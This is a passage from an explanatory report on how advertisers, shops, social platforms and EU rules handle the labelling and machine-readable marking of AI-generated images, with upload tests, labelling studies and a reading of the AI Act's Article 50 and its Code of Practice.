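In the meantime, platforms depend heavily on what advertisers declare. Meta shows "AI info" on certain adverts based on the advertiser's declaration. Google introduced an AI setting across five advertising products in July 2026 and made advertisers, rather than the websites that carry the adverts, responsible for using it. In two of these products, nobody can withdraw a declaration after entering it. This creates a lasting record, but a media buyer who isn't sure about the flooded street may leave the field empty until someone confirms the answer.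 TikTok labels adverts on different grounds from Meta and Google, so the media buyer may have to answer a different question on each platform.

Google shows the information to the public in a panel called "How this ad was made", in its My Ad Center. The Commission requires a label that people can notice without special tools or deliberate action. A panel that the viewer has to open probably doesn't meet this standard on its own, so an advertiser in Europe shouldn't rely on it to label a deep fake.

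### Product images and Google Merchant Center

Online shops upload product pictures to Google Merchant Center, which supplies Google's shopping results and adverts. Google's *AI-generated content* requires every image made with generative AI to have IPTC's value for AI-generated media in its Digital Source Type metadata field. Merchants must not remove this value, and Google also tells them to preserve the separate value for composites with synthetic elements. The ban on removal dates back at least to Google's *Preserving metadata tags for AI-generated images in Merchant Center* (2024).

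This rule is broader than the other advertising rules because it requires the mark even on an AI picture that shows the product accurately. It is also easy to follow, since the merchant only has to leave a text field unchanged.

A shop can still break the rule if its own software removes the required metadata. Rolands_Kundzins, in *Shopify CDN stripping IPTC metadata of images*, described an AI picture of dining chairs that had the required value when downloaded from the generator but had lost it in the copy on Shopify's delivery network. A reply on Shopify's developer forum said the company was investigating but had no date for a fix. The merchant said others had the same problem, but one report isn't enough to tell how many shops are affected.

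Shopify's customers can't fix this by editing the picture, because the network may strip the value again after the next upload. They could host the product pictures elsewhere, but few small shops will do that for one metadata field. IPTC's *Google reminds publishers and merchants not to strip metadata from images* supports Google's rule and asks the makers of shop software such as Magento and WooCommerce to preserve metadata. One change at such a company would help thousands of merchants. Google could also tell merchants when a file arrives without metadata.

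### The retailers' request for an exemption

EuroCommerce, a European retail association whose members include Amazon, H&M, Inditex and Ikea, asked the Commission to limit the EU's labelling duty six weeks before it began. Its letter of 18 June, *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), argued that commercial content should not count as a deep fake if nobody intends it to mislead, and gave the example of an AI-generated living room that shows off a sofa. Claims Journal's *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (2026) reports that Zalando has cut the cost of producing content by 90% with AI, and that H&M and Zara use AI clones of models.

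The retailers made three main arguments. First, they said a deep fake should involve deception, and cited a glossary written while the AI Act was being prepared that describes people appearing to say or do things they never did. Second, they warned of "disclosure fatigue", in which people see so many labels that they stop noticing them. Third, they said companies often depend on other firms' AI systems and have little control over them.

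The first argument conflicts with the Act's definition, which covers objects and places as well as people and depends on whether content would falsely appear authentic, not on what its maker intended. An intention test would also be hard to enforce, since an authority would need internal messages to find out why the retailer made a sofa look softer. The third argument is stronger for machine-readable marks, which the AI system has to write, than for visible labels, since a retailer can print "AI" on a picture whichever system made it.

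Disclosure fatigue is the retailers' best argument. Broadcasters and advertising sales houses also warned of "systemic over-labelling" in their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026). They objected that, under the draft guidelines, an advert would be judged by its effect on the most easily misled viewer instead of an average one.

Supporters of transparency replied that people have a right to know when the pictures and voices in advertisements are synthetic, according to The Next Web's *Retailers want AI-generated ads exempt from EU transparency rules* (2026). They also argue that an exemption would create a loophole in one of the areas where AI content is most likely to mislead. A retailer does have a direct interest in making a sofa look better than it is, unlike a newspaper illustrating an article about furniture.

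The Commission gave the retailers part of what they wanted in its final guidelines of 20 July. An advertiser may show a real product against an AI-generated background without a label, provided the advert doesn't mislead people about the product. This covers a faithful photograph of a sofa in an AI-generated living room. But the Commission didn't make intention a condition, and it still tells advertisers to consider children, elderly people and others whom AI content could more easily mislead.

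Advertisers can also rarely rely on the lighter rules for artistic and fictional works. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* explains that purely commercial content doesn't qualify, although a particular advert can be evidently creative. A realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product needs a normal label. This compromise seems reasonable because it exempts most harmless scenery but requires a label where the content could mislead a customer about the product or the person recommending it.

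### How labels change the response to an advert

Advertisers have a commercial reason to avoid labels. PPC Land reports that IAB bases much of its case against labelling everything on a finding from NYU Stern, a business school, that telling people generative AI had helped to make an advert reduced its click-through rate by 31.5%. At that rate, an advert that would normally get 100 clicks would get about 69 from the same number of views. PPC Land doesn't describe the study's design, so the size of the effect may depend on the product, the wording of the label or the audience.

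A survey that IAB cites seems more favourable than the NYU figure, but it doesn't show that labels are harmless. In it, 73% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers said that knowing AI had made an advert would make them more likely to buy or have no effect, which leaves up to 27% who might be less likely to buy. If all of them stopped clicking, and they normally click as often as everyone else, an advert would lose 27% of its clicks, which isn't far from the NYU figure. People's answers are also a poor guide to what they do when an advert appears.

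Advertising executives also overestimate how much young people like AI-generated adverts. PPC Land's *IAB introduces disclosure framework* reports that 82% of executives believed Gen Z and Millennial consumers felt positive about the adverts, while 45% of those consumers did.

A label that reduces clicks doesn't necessarily correct a false impression. *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, cites a study by Gallegos and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*, which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The study tested messages rather than adverts, so it doesn't contradict the drop in clicks. A label might put some people off an advert for flood insurance, while those who read on still come away believing that floods like the one pictured are common in their area. The insurer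 could address this better with a sentence such as "This street is not real".

Labels can also affect adverts that don't have them. IAB warns of an "implied-truth effect", in which people find unlabelled content more credible because other content has a label. If the insurer labels its AI street and a competitor doesn't, viewers may take the competitor's AI street for a photograph, which would give the competitor credibility while the insurer loses clicks for being honest. But hiding AI is also risky. In a study of 3,000 US adults by the media company Raptive, people who merely suspected that content was AI-generated trusted it far less, and were 14% less likely to consider buying the products advertised next to it.

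IAB recommends that companies test labels on their own campaigns and measure how many people notice the label, click and buy. Advertising platforms could easily run such tests by showing the same advert with and without a label to randomly chosen viewers. The results would also matter for enforcement, because a label could cost an advertiser more than the penalty for leaving it out. Suppose a click is worth $2 to the insurer and a label reduces clicks by 31.5%. If the advert would get more than about 1,600 clicks without a label, adding one would cost the insurer more than New York's $1,000 penalty for a first violation.

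## Social platforms and reposts: marks that are read, ignored or discarded

When the newspaper posts the picture of the flooded street on Instagram, users see a copy that the platform made. They learn that AI made the picture only if the platform finds a mark in the file or the newspaper declares it, and if the app then shows a label where people look.

### What happens to an uploaded file

The newspaper's phone app may shrink the picture before sending it, to save data. When the file arrives, the platform's software can search the metadata for a sign of AI and record the newspaper's answer to any question about AI use. If either points to AI, the software adds an entry to the platform's database under that post's number. It also re-encodes the picture in the sizes phones need, usually without the metadata. Each time someone opens the post, the app fetches one of these copies and the database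 entry, and shows a label next to the picture.

The platform finds no marks if its software re-encodes the picture before looking for them, or if the phone app has already dropped the metadata. This may explain why, in a March 2026 test by Indicator, a publication about online deception, the device used for an upload affected whether the platform labelled an AI file.

If another user shares the newspaper's post within Instagram, the app can look up the same database entry and show the label again. But a screenshot, screen recording or downloaded file doesn't include that entry, so the next platform receives the image of the flooded street as a new picture with no label. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, notes that the EU's election guidelines recommend keeping labels when users share content on the same platform, which doesn't help when they repost it elsewhere.

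A platform could solve part of this problem by writing its label into the files that users download. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI files to four platforms and downloaded them again where they could. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark, both in ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so for some files, and Instagram and X mostly did not. If someone downloads a TikTok video of the flooded street and posts it on a platform that reads Content Credentials, that platform could label it.

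The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a simpler test. The newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials from OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials, and only YouTube added a label. The label read "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI, and appeared in the description, which users had to open.

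One video can't show how often platforms fail, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to label AI images but not video. TikTok's failure is harder to excuse. According to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024), it had announced in May 2024 that it would read Content Credentials and label AI images and videos from other companies' tools.

### What the platforms require

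Rijsbosch and colleagues compared the rules of four large platforms in August 2026. The table adds a change that Instagram announced on 2 December.

| Platform | What uploaders must label | How the platform looks for AI | Where its labels appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio; since December, realistic images too | Meta's own tools, industry-standard marks | On the post, or only in its description |
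| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people, if AI-generated or significantly edited | TikTok's own effects, Content Credentials | On the post |
| X | Nothing | Not disclosed | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's own tools, Content Credentials, an internal detector | On the video, or only in its description |

Until December, the newspaper didn't have to label the flooded street on Instagram, because it is a still picture. Meta required labels for realistic video and audio, but its help page stated that Meta "does not require a label for images". Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that, under the new rule, Instagram stops recommending users who leave realistic AI images or videos unlabelled. Instagram had already taken a similar step with accounts that feature an AI-generated person,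 which must now label their profile or lose recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

YouTube asks creators to answer "Yes" or "No" under "AI use" when they upload a video. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* promises that a "Yes" won't reduce the video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. In May 2026 YouTube began to label photorealistic AI videos that creators hadn't declared. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that the company moved the label for long videos from the description to directly below the player, and that it didn't explain how its detector works.

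X offers creators an AI label but doesn't require them to use it, although it bans some kinds of manipulated media. In January 2026, a British parliamentary briefing found no specific AI labels on X, only the notes that users write about each other's posts. X had added automatic labels by August.

LinkedIn requires users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead people, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people respond to AI labels. Pinterest looks for IPTC's metadata and also runs software that tries to recognise AI images that carry no marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 40 platforms in spring 2025. Eighteen had rules on labelling AI content, and only nine mentioned looking for marks in uploaded files.

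Instagram's new penalty could change what creators do, but only if the platform finds enough of the unlabelled posts. Suppose a label reduces a post's views by 10%, and losing recommendations reduces them by 50%. Creators who hide their use of AI would then still get more views on average than those who label it, as long as the chance of detection is below 20%.

### How often platforms label AI files

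In autumn 2025, Indicator ran the first large test for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content*, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools. Google and Meta often failed to label content that their own generators had made, so poor coordination between competitors doesn't explain all the failures. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the results and said that labelling would improve.

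In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that every platform except Instagram had improved. On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the 17 images and videos they had made with ten generators, all showing a person walking down a street. They uploaded only the eight videos to YouTube. When they checked 24 hours later, the four platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

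| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the second test included tools from seven more companies. But Instagram also improved on the files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, labelling all five in September. Five files are too few to give a precise rate, but luck can't plausibly explain the rise from 14%. TikTok labelled three of the same five.

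At Instagram's March rate, the creator in the invented example would have gained from hiding the use of AI, but at the September rate the creator would lose if the file still had its mark. The researchers uploaded files straight from the generators, while a creator who wants to avoid a label can upload a screenshot.

### Marks that survive but go unread

IPTC compared Indicator's results with the marks that each generator writes and found a pattern in the platforms' mistakes in March. OpenAI and Google put IPTC's value for AI-generated content inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta AI put the same value in the ordinary Digital Source Type field, outside any manifest. A platform has to check both places to find all three companies' marks.

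LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, apparently because it looked only for manifests. Instagram apparently looked only at the ordinary field. Pinterest checked both, but its software couldn't interpret the more complex manifests from Google, which used a different version of the standard from OpenAI's. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one generator in three, which would explain why both scored 67%.

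If the designer had made the flooded street with Meta AI, the file could have reached LinkedIn with its mark intact and still received no label. The library, the agency or the newspaper could not have prevented this by preserving metadata more carefully. IPTC recommends that generators write the value in both places, which AI companies could do without waiting for platforms to change their software. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, blames the platforms more, and thinks they could support C2PA "tomorrow" if they wanted to.

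IPTC inferred all this from which posts received labels, since the platforms don't publish their code. Some of these inferences were out of date by September, when Instagram labelled files from OpenAI, Google, Grok and Runway, all of which have Content Credentials, and TikTok labelled a Meta AI image that had only the ordinary field. Both platforms have probably begun to read more kinds of mark, although a detector that examines the picture itself could have produced the same results.

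The September test also showed new gaps. The table counts the labels for each generator across the four platforms.

| Generator | Machine-readable marks found in the files | Uploads that received a label |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Content Credentials, SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Content Credentials | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | 5 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | A metadata entry called "AIGC" | 3 of 4 |
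| Meta AI | Digital Source Type | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | Content Credentials, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials; SynthID in the image only | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe Firefly | Content Credentials | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | A metadata entry called "AIGC" | 1 of 7 |

Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. They missed the other 18 although each file had a mark that free tools could find. TikTok says it reads Content Credentials but missed both files from OpenAI. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although in March it had labelled everything from OpenAI. The September video came from OpenAI's page for developers, which may mark files differently from its consumer apps. YouTube labelled Luma's video, so it can apparently detect some AI content from the picture alone, or from the visible watermark that Luma adds.

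A platform may also read a mark and not tell its users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Researchers can't tell from an unlabeled post whether the platform read the mark, but a regulator with access to the platform's records could.

### AI content in ordinary feeds

Upload tests start with files whose origin the researchers know, but many files in ordinary feeds have already passed through several hands, and researchers have to judge by eye which are AI-made. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined 500 of them closely. They found 400 of the 500 by searching for words such as "war", "storm" and "police". Of those 400 posts, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label.

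With only 43 deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the whole sample of 500 had a median of 160,000 views.

The labelling rate in the feeds is about half the rate for freshly generated files with marks. A likely reason is that marks are lost when people download, edit and repost videos before they become popular. But some of the 43 may have come from generators that write no marks, and some creators may have removed the marks on purpose.

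Labels can also be easy to miss. In the full set of posts, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, and users had to open the description to see the rest. Marks inside the picture survive reposting better, but they were uncommon. Of 141 posts with AI-generated or similar computer-generated scenes, 31 had a visible mark such as a generator's logo, and on 14 of those the only mark was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers wouldn't recognise.

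The platforms' own statistics don't show what share of AI content they label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports the number of posts with an "AI info" label, but counts only posts whose label users have seen or tapped. Calculating the share Meta labels would also require an estimate of how many AI posts have no label.

### Real photographs labelled as AI

A platform that reads every mark can still mislead people if it doesn't distinguish AI editing from AI generation. If a photographer uses AI to erase a speck of dust from a picture of a real flood, the editing software correctly records the edit, but the platform then tells users that AI made the photograph.

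In 2024, users complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on images that AI had not made. Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI info", as Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount. In September 2024, it also moved the label on content that people had only edited with AI into a menu, according to TechYes' *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content*. Fully generated content kept the prominent label.

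The "AI info" label is seldom wrong, mainly because it is so vague. Viewers can't tell from it whether AI generated a whole picture of a flood or only removed dust from a real photo. Putting the label in a menu is sensible for minor edits like dust removal, but most users will never open the menu. They will therefore also miss the label on edits that change what a picture shows, such as erasing rescue workers from a flooded street.

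A platform could use IPTC's separate values for generated and edited pictures to show a more precise label. TikTok's automatic label already makes this distinction in some cases. Users who tap it on a phone may see "AI-generated" or "AI-modified", though neither term shows how much an edit matters.

Photographers also need a way to correct mistaken AI labels. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, where people could appeal against an AI label on human-made work. YouTube now lets creators remove a label that its internal detector has added, but not one based on more reliable evidence. This distinction is reasonable, but it means creators of AI videos can also remove correct labels that the detector added.

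Instagram's December rule makes a false detection more harmful, since the photographer may lose recommendations. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and creators can ask for a review. But creators are less likely to notice a smaller audience than a wrong label, so the review will help only if Instagram tells them what has happened.

### What labels do to the posts without them

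The implied-truth effect that IAB warns advertisers about could also occur on social platforms, where labels on some posts might make unlabelled AI pictures more convincing. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each person saw 12 mock Instagram posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI images. One group saw no labels. In two other groups, three of the six AI images were labelled, as "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. After each post, participants rated how likely it was that the event had happened.

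On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 0.09, whichever wording it used. Seeing labels also raised the ratings of unlabelled posts by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. Most of the extra trust may therefore have gone to real photographs, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

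These figures give a rough estimate of the share of AI images a platform has to label before its labels do more good than harm. If the platform labels a share *s*, the labels lower the average rating of AI images by 0.091*s*, and greater trust in the unlabelled ones raises it by 0.019(1 − *s*). The two effects are equal when *s* is about 17%, or about 11% with the smaller increase of 0.011 for AI images.

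Instagram's labelling rate in March 2026 was 14%, which is between the two estimates. The rates from the September uploads and the 33% rate for deepfakes in ordinary feeds are far above both. The estimate assumes that users trust unlabelled posts equally whether the platform labels 10% or 50% of AI images. But people who rarely see a label may draw no conclusion from its absence, which would lower the break-even point.

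Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested a different danger, that people take an AI label as a sign of whether a claim is true. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and for the last group the labeling was wrong on a third of the posts.

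People rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images had labels, compared with 82.1% when they didn't. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

A ten-year-old photograph of a real flood, posted as today's news, correctly has no AI label. Users who have learned to look for a label may be more inclined to believe the caption when there isn't one. To correct them, a platform would need a separate notice about the date or the claim.

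The same participants mostly liked labels but didn't fully trust them. Of those who had seen labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms. Yet in the group where every AI image had a label, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without one. The question may have prompted this answer, but the result suggests that even perfect labelling wouldn't convince everyone. Asked which mistake was worse, 33.6% chose a missing label on an AI image, 17.4% chose a false label on a human-made one, and 47.5% thought both were equally bad.

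Two other papers differ on how strong these side effects are. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share true posts. *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images changed people's beliefs about who or what had made the images, but not about whether they were true. Its second experiment found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, because labels made these images seem more human-made but also made people more suspicious in general, and the two reactions cancelled out.

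The experiments measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked participants whether an event had happened, while *It Works When It Works* measured whether people thought a human had made the image. In the two studies that describe their posts in detail, participants also judged each post as a task, without the names, comments and like counts that guide people on a real platform. The most useful next test would be for a platform to show labels to some users of its own feed and not to others.

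Labelling real photographs too could reduce the side effect. In earlier research on fact-checking labels, the extra trust in unmarked headlines disappeared when the checked ones had a "Verified" label. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" in the description when Content Credentials confirm it. But few photographs reach a platform with such credentials, so many genuine ones could look suspicious if people came to expect the label.

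## European rules: duties for those who make or use AI systems, encouragement for those who pass content on

Platforms have mostly decided for themselves which marks to read and which labels to show. The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, change little about this. They bind *providers*, who offer an AI system under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one professionally. A stock library, picture agency or platform that only passes on other people's pictures is neither a provider nor a deployer.

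### What AI companies must do

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark the images, video, audio and text that their systems generate, so that software can recognise them as AI-made. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), providers must also give people who may see the content a way to detect the marks, so a watermark that only its maker can read doesn't satisfy the Act.

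The provider is the company that offers the app, even if it built the app on another firm's model. If the app loses the model developer's watermark, as often seemed to happen in the 2025 test of image generators, the provider now has to fix this. The provider can rely on the developer's watermark, but remains responsible if the pictures its customers download don't have one. The duty also covers open-source systems and companies outside the EU that offer their systems there.

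Ordinary editing needs no mark. The Commission's examples include removing dust spots, cropping slightly, and filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape. Removing or inserting people needs a mark if it changes the picture's meaning. If a contributor uses AI to erase two rescue workers from a photograph of a real flood, the editing software should mark the file, although Adobe Stock might let the contributor leave the AI box empty.

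Software can't easily judge whether the two figures were a distraction in the picture or its main subject, so a cautious provider will probably mark every image that has had something removed. More real photographs would then have an AI mark, and platforms could wrongly label them as AI-made.

The Act requires a record that AI made or changed the picture, but not a history of what happened to it afterwards. The Commission says that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A provider can therefore comply without naming the designer who made the picture of the flooded street, which answers part of the privacy objection to Content Credentials.

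The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended, but Luma may still have been within the law in September, when researchers found only a visible watermark on its files.

Providers and deployers who break Article 50 risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine would be €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €7,500 for a picture agency with a turnover of €250,000, the median in Bauernschmitt's survey. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties, and anyone can complain to them.

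### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't prescribe a particular kind of mark. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) offers companies a more specific way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Signatories must carry out the measures the Code says they "will" take, but the measures they are "encouraged" to take are optional.

For images, video and audio, signatories normally have to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They may use a single technique if they can prove that it works at least as well. Fingerprints are optional and aren't enough alone.

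In the September test, files from six generators seemed to have only metadata. If those generators really add no watermark, they would fall short of the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could still argue that metadata alone satisfies the Act, but metadata is hard to call robust when a screenshot removes it.

Signatories must also test whether their marks survive compression, screenshots, cropping, format changes, and printing and scanning. A picture goes through much the same operations between a library and a reader's phone. But Bontcheva and colleagues set no minimum survival rate. Companies use their own benchmarks until the field agrees on common ones, so two companies could both report success with very different watermarks.

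Measure 1.2 of the Code requires a signatory's AI tool to keep the metadata marks on files that people load into it, as far as technically feasible. If the retoucher opens the library's marked picture in such a tool to extend the sky, the exported file should still show that AI made the street. The measure also bars signatories from selling or advertising tools whose purpose is to get around the marks.

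Signatories must also forbid users and third parties, in their terms of use or documentation, to intentionally remove or tamper with metadata marks. The designer accepted the AI company's terms, but the newspaper that later licenses the picture has no contract with that company. The ban also probably does not cover a newspaper whose publishing system drops metadata by default, because that removal is not intentional. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee compliance further down the chain.

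The ban could still apply to a newspaper that generates its own pictures and follows IPTC's advice to replace the manifest at publication. The Code allows people to replace metadata when necessary to keep the information accurate and working. The newspaper probably meets this condition if it puts the AI entry into its new manifest, but not if it leaves the entry out.

Under the Code, signatories that run a platform or search engine, or otherwise distribute content to the public, are only "encouraged" to make sure that the service preserves metadata marks. Google and Meta could therefore keep every promise in the Code while YouTube and Instagram continued to strip the metadata from uploads.

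The Code could help more with checking. Signatories must offer their detectors free of charge, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers always get free, unlimited access. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this through a shared detector, a standard way to send a query to the right detector, or an openly readable marker in the picture that shows which detector to use. A picture editor would then not have to guess whether to try Google's detector or OpenAI's.

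### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, 219 had signed the section on labelling, and some had signed both. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs had signed the section on marking.

Getty Images is the only large stock library on the list, and it signed both sections. Bria.ai, which supplies AI content to DepositPhotos, also signed both. Adobe, Shutterstock, Freepik and Canva are not on the list, and neither are the agencies that distributed SalamPix's pictures. The advertising group Dentsu signed the section on labelling, as did 16 south-eastern European offices of McCann, Initiative and Universal Media, and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

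Adobe hasn't signed the Code, which isn't a breach, but it must still mark what Firefly generates and show in some other way that its method complies. It can also expect more questions from the authorities. Getty has signed, but the binding measures cover it only when it provides or uses an AI system. When it distributes pictures to the public, the Code only encourages it to preserve marks, so some of the files it delivers may lose them.

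### When a picture needs a visible label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when an image, video or recording is a deep fake. The mark the AI company puts in the file doesn't meet this requirement, because people can't see it. Deployers must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

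This exception does not cover pictures. Suppose a newspaper uses AI to write an article about flood insurance and to generate the picture above it, and an editor checks both. The article needs no label, but the picture does if it is a deep fake.

Under the Act, a deep fake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered. It must resemble an existing person, animal, thing, place or event and wrongly seem "authentic or truthful" to someone who sees or hears it. The Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to include a street that could plausibly exist, so the flooded street can qualify even though it is not a real place. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not qualify, because nobody would believe it was real.

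Whether a picture would mislead depends partly on where it appears. Newspaper readers may well take the flooded street for a photograph, but video game players would not expect a game's scenery to be real. The Commission usually treats background changes in product adverts as minor, but warns that substantial AI changes to the background of a journalistic image may affect whether people find it authentic. Erasing the rescue workers from a news photograph could therefore make it a deep fake.

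Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it may be less intrusive, for example in a film's credits. If a work is both creative and informative, the normal rule applies.

The label must be easy to notice, and the Commission rejects labels that are, for example, under layers of menus. Deployers may use a platform's labelling tool to meet their duty, but only if the resulting label complies. A newspaper that generates a deep fake and relies on an Instagram label hidden in the post's description probably breaks the rule.

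Bontcheva and colleagues specify a label with the letters "AI" as its main element. The EU offers free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified", because people in user tests found labels clearer with such a word. Signatories must put the label in the picture itself or display it so that it appears to be on the picture. Only a label in the picture itself would normally remain when the picture is next passed on.

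Pictures made before 2 August 2026 don't need a label, even if someone publishes them later. All 432.5 million items flagged as AI on Adobe Stock in March 2026 are therefore exempt, and newspapers may go on licensing them for years. The Commission encourages businesses to label old deep fakes but doesn't expect them to audit existing databases. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication counts rather than the date of creation.

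This exemption will also make the rule harder to enforce. A designer who generated the image of the flooded street in October can say it dates from July. A signed manifest with a time stamp could disprove this, but only if the manifest is still in the file or someone has stored a copy.

### The broadcasters' complaint about too many labels

The European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May, and broadcasters objected the following month. EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) summarises a joint letter from the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, and associations of private broadcasters and advertising sales houses. Like the retailers, they feared that people would stop noticing labels, because the definition of a deep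 fake was so broad that broadcasters would have to label large amounts of harmless content.

The broadcasters asked that the definition cover only content with a real risk of deception, that labels not stay on screen or keep returning, and that labelling standards take account of broadcasters' existing editorial responsibility.

The first request was the most successful. In the final text, the Commission says that content might not count as a deep fake if its audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. A scene doesn't need a label if real actors perform in front of an AI-generated prairie, or if a science presenter walks through the mountains while an animation behind them shows the glaciers retreating. But fully AI-generated actors and invented scenes in documentaries are likely to need a label.

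The Commission kept its stricter test for audiences that include children or elderly people. For a channel that anyone can watch, the test becomes roughly whether the content could mislead almost anybody.

The final text by Bontcheva and colleagues is a compromise on when to show the label. It requires signatories to show it at the start of a video, after advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. It recommends a permanent label only where that is possible and appropriate. This seems reasonable, because broadcast viewers who tune in late would miss a label shown only at the start.

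Editorial responsibility still exempts only text. The broadcasters have a point that editors check pictures as well as text. But an editor can correct a false sentence in an AI-written article, whereas a picture of a flood that never happened is still false after an editor approves it.

### What the Commission asks of distributors

The European Commission says in paragraph 16 of the guidelines that hosting services, platforms and broadcasters are not deployers if they only distribute AI content that others made. It "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, where proportionate and technically feasible. It also encourages other professionals who distribute content to inform their audience (paragraph 17).

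Companies that pass content on are only encouraged to keep the label, so a market surveillance authority can't fine them for removing it. If a deployer's contract requires the distributor to keep the label, as the Commission suggests, a distributor that crops it out breaches the contract but doesn't violate the AI Act.

In *The Transparency Obligations of the AI Act Take Effect on 2 August* (2026), CEPIC, the European trade association for picture agencies, recommends that agencies keep using IPTC's metadata fields to identify AI content and ask their customers to read and preserve them. Agencies may also add Content Credentials and watermarks. CEPIC says its members don't need to sign the Code to comply with the law.

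This is sensible advice for resellers, because filling in a metadata field takes almost no effort. An agency that runs its own generator needs more than this, because ordinary IPTC fields are unsigned and easily lost.

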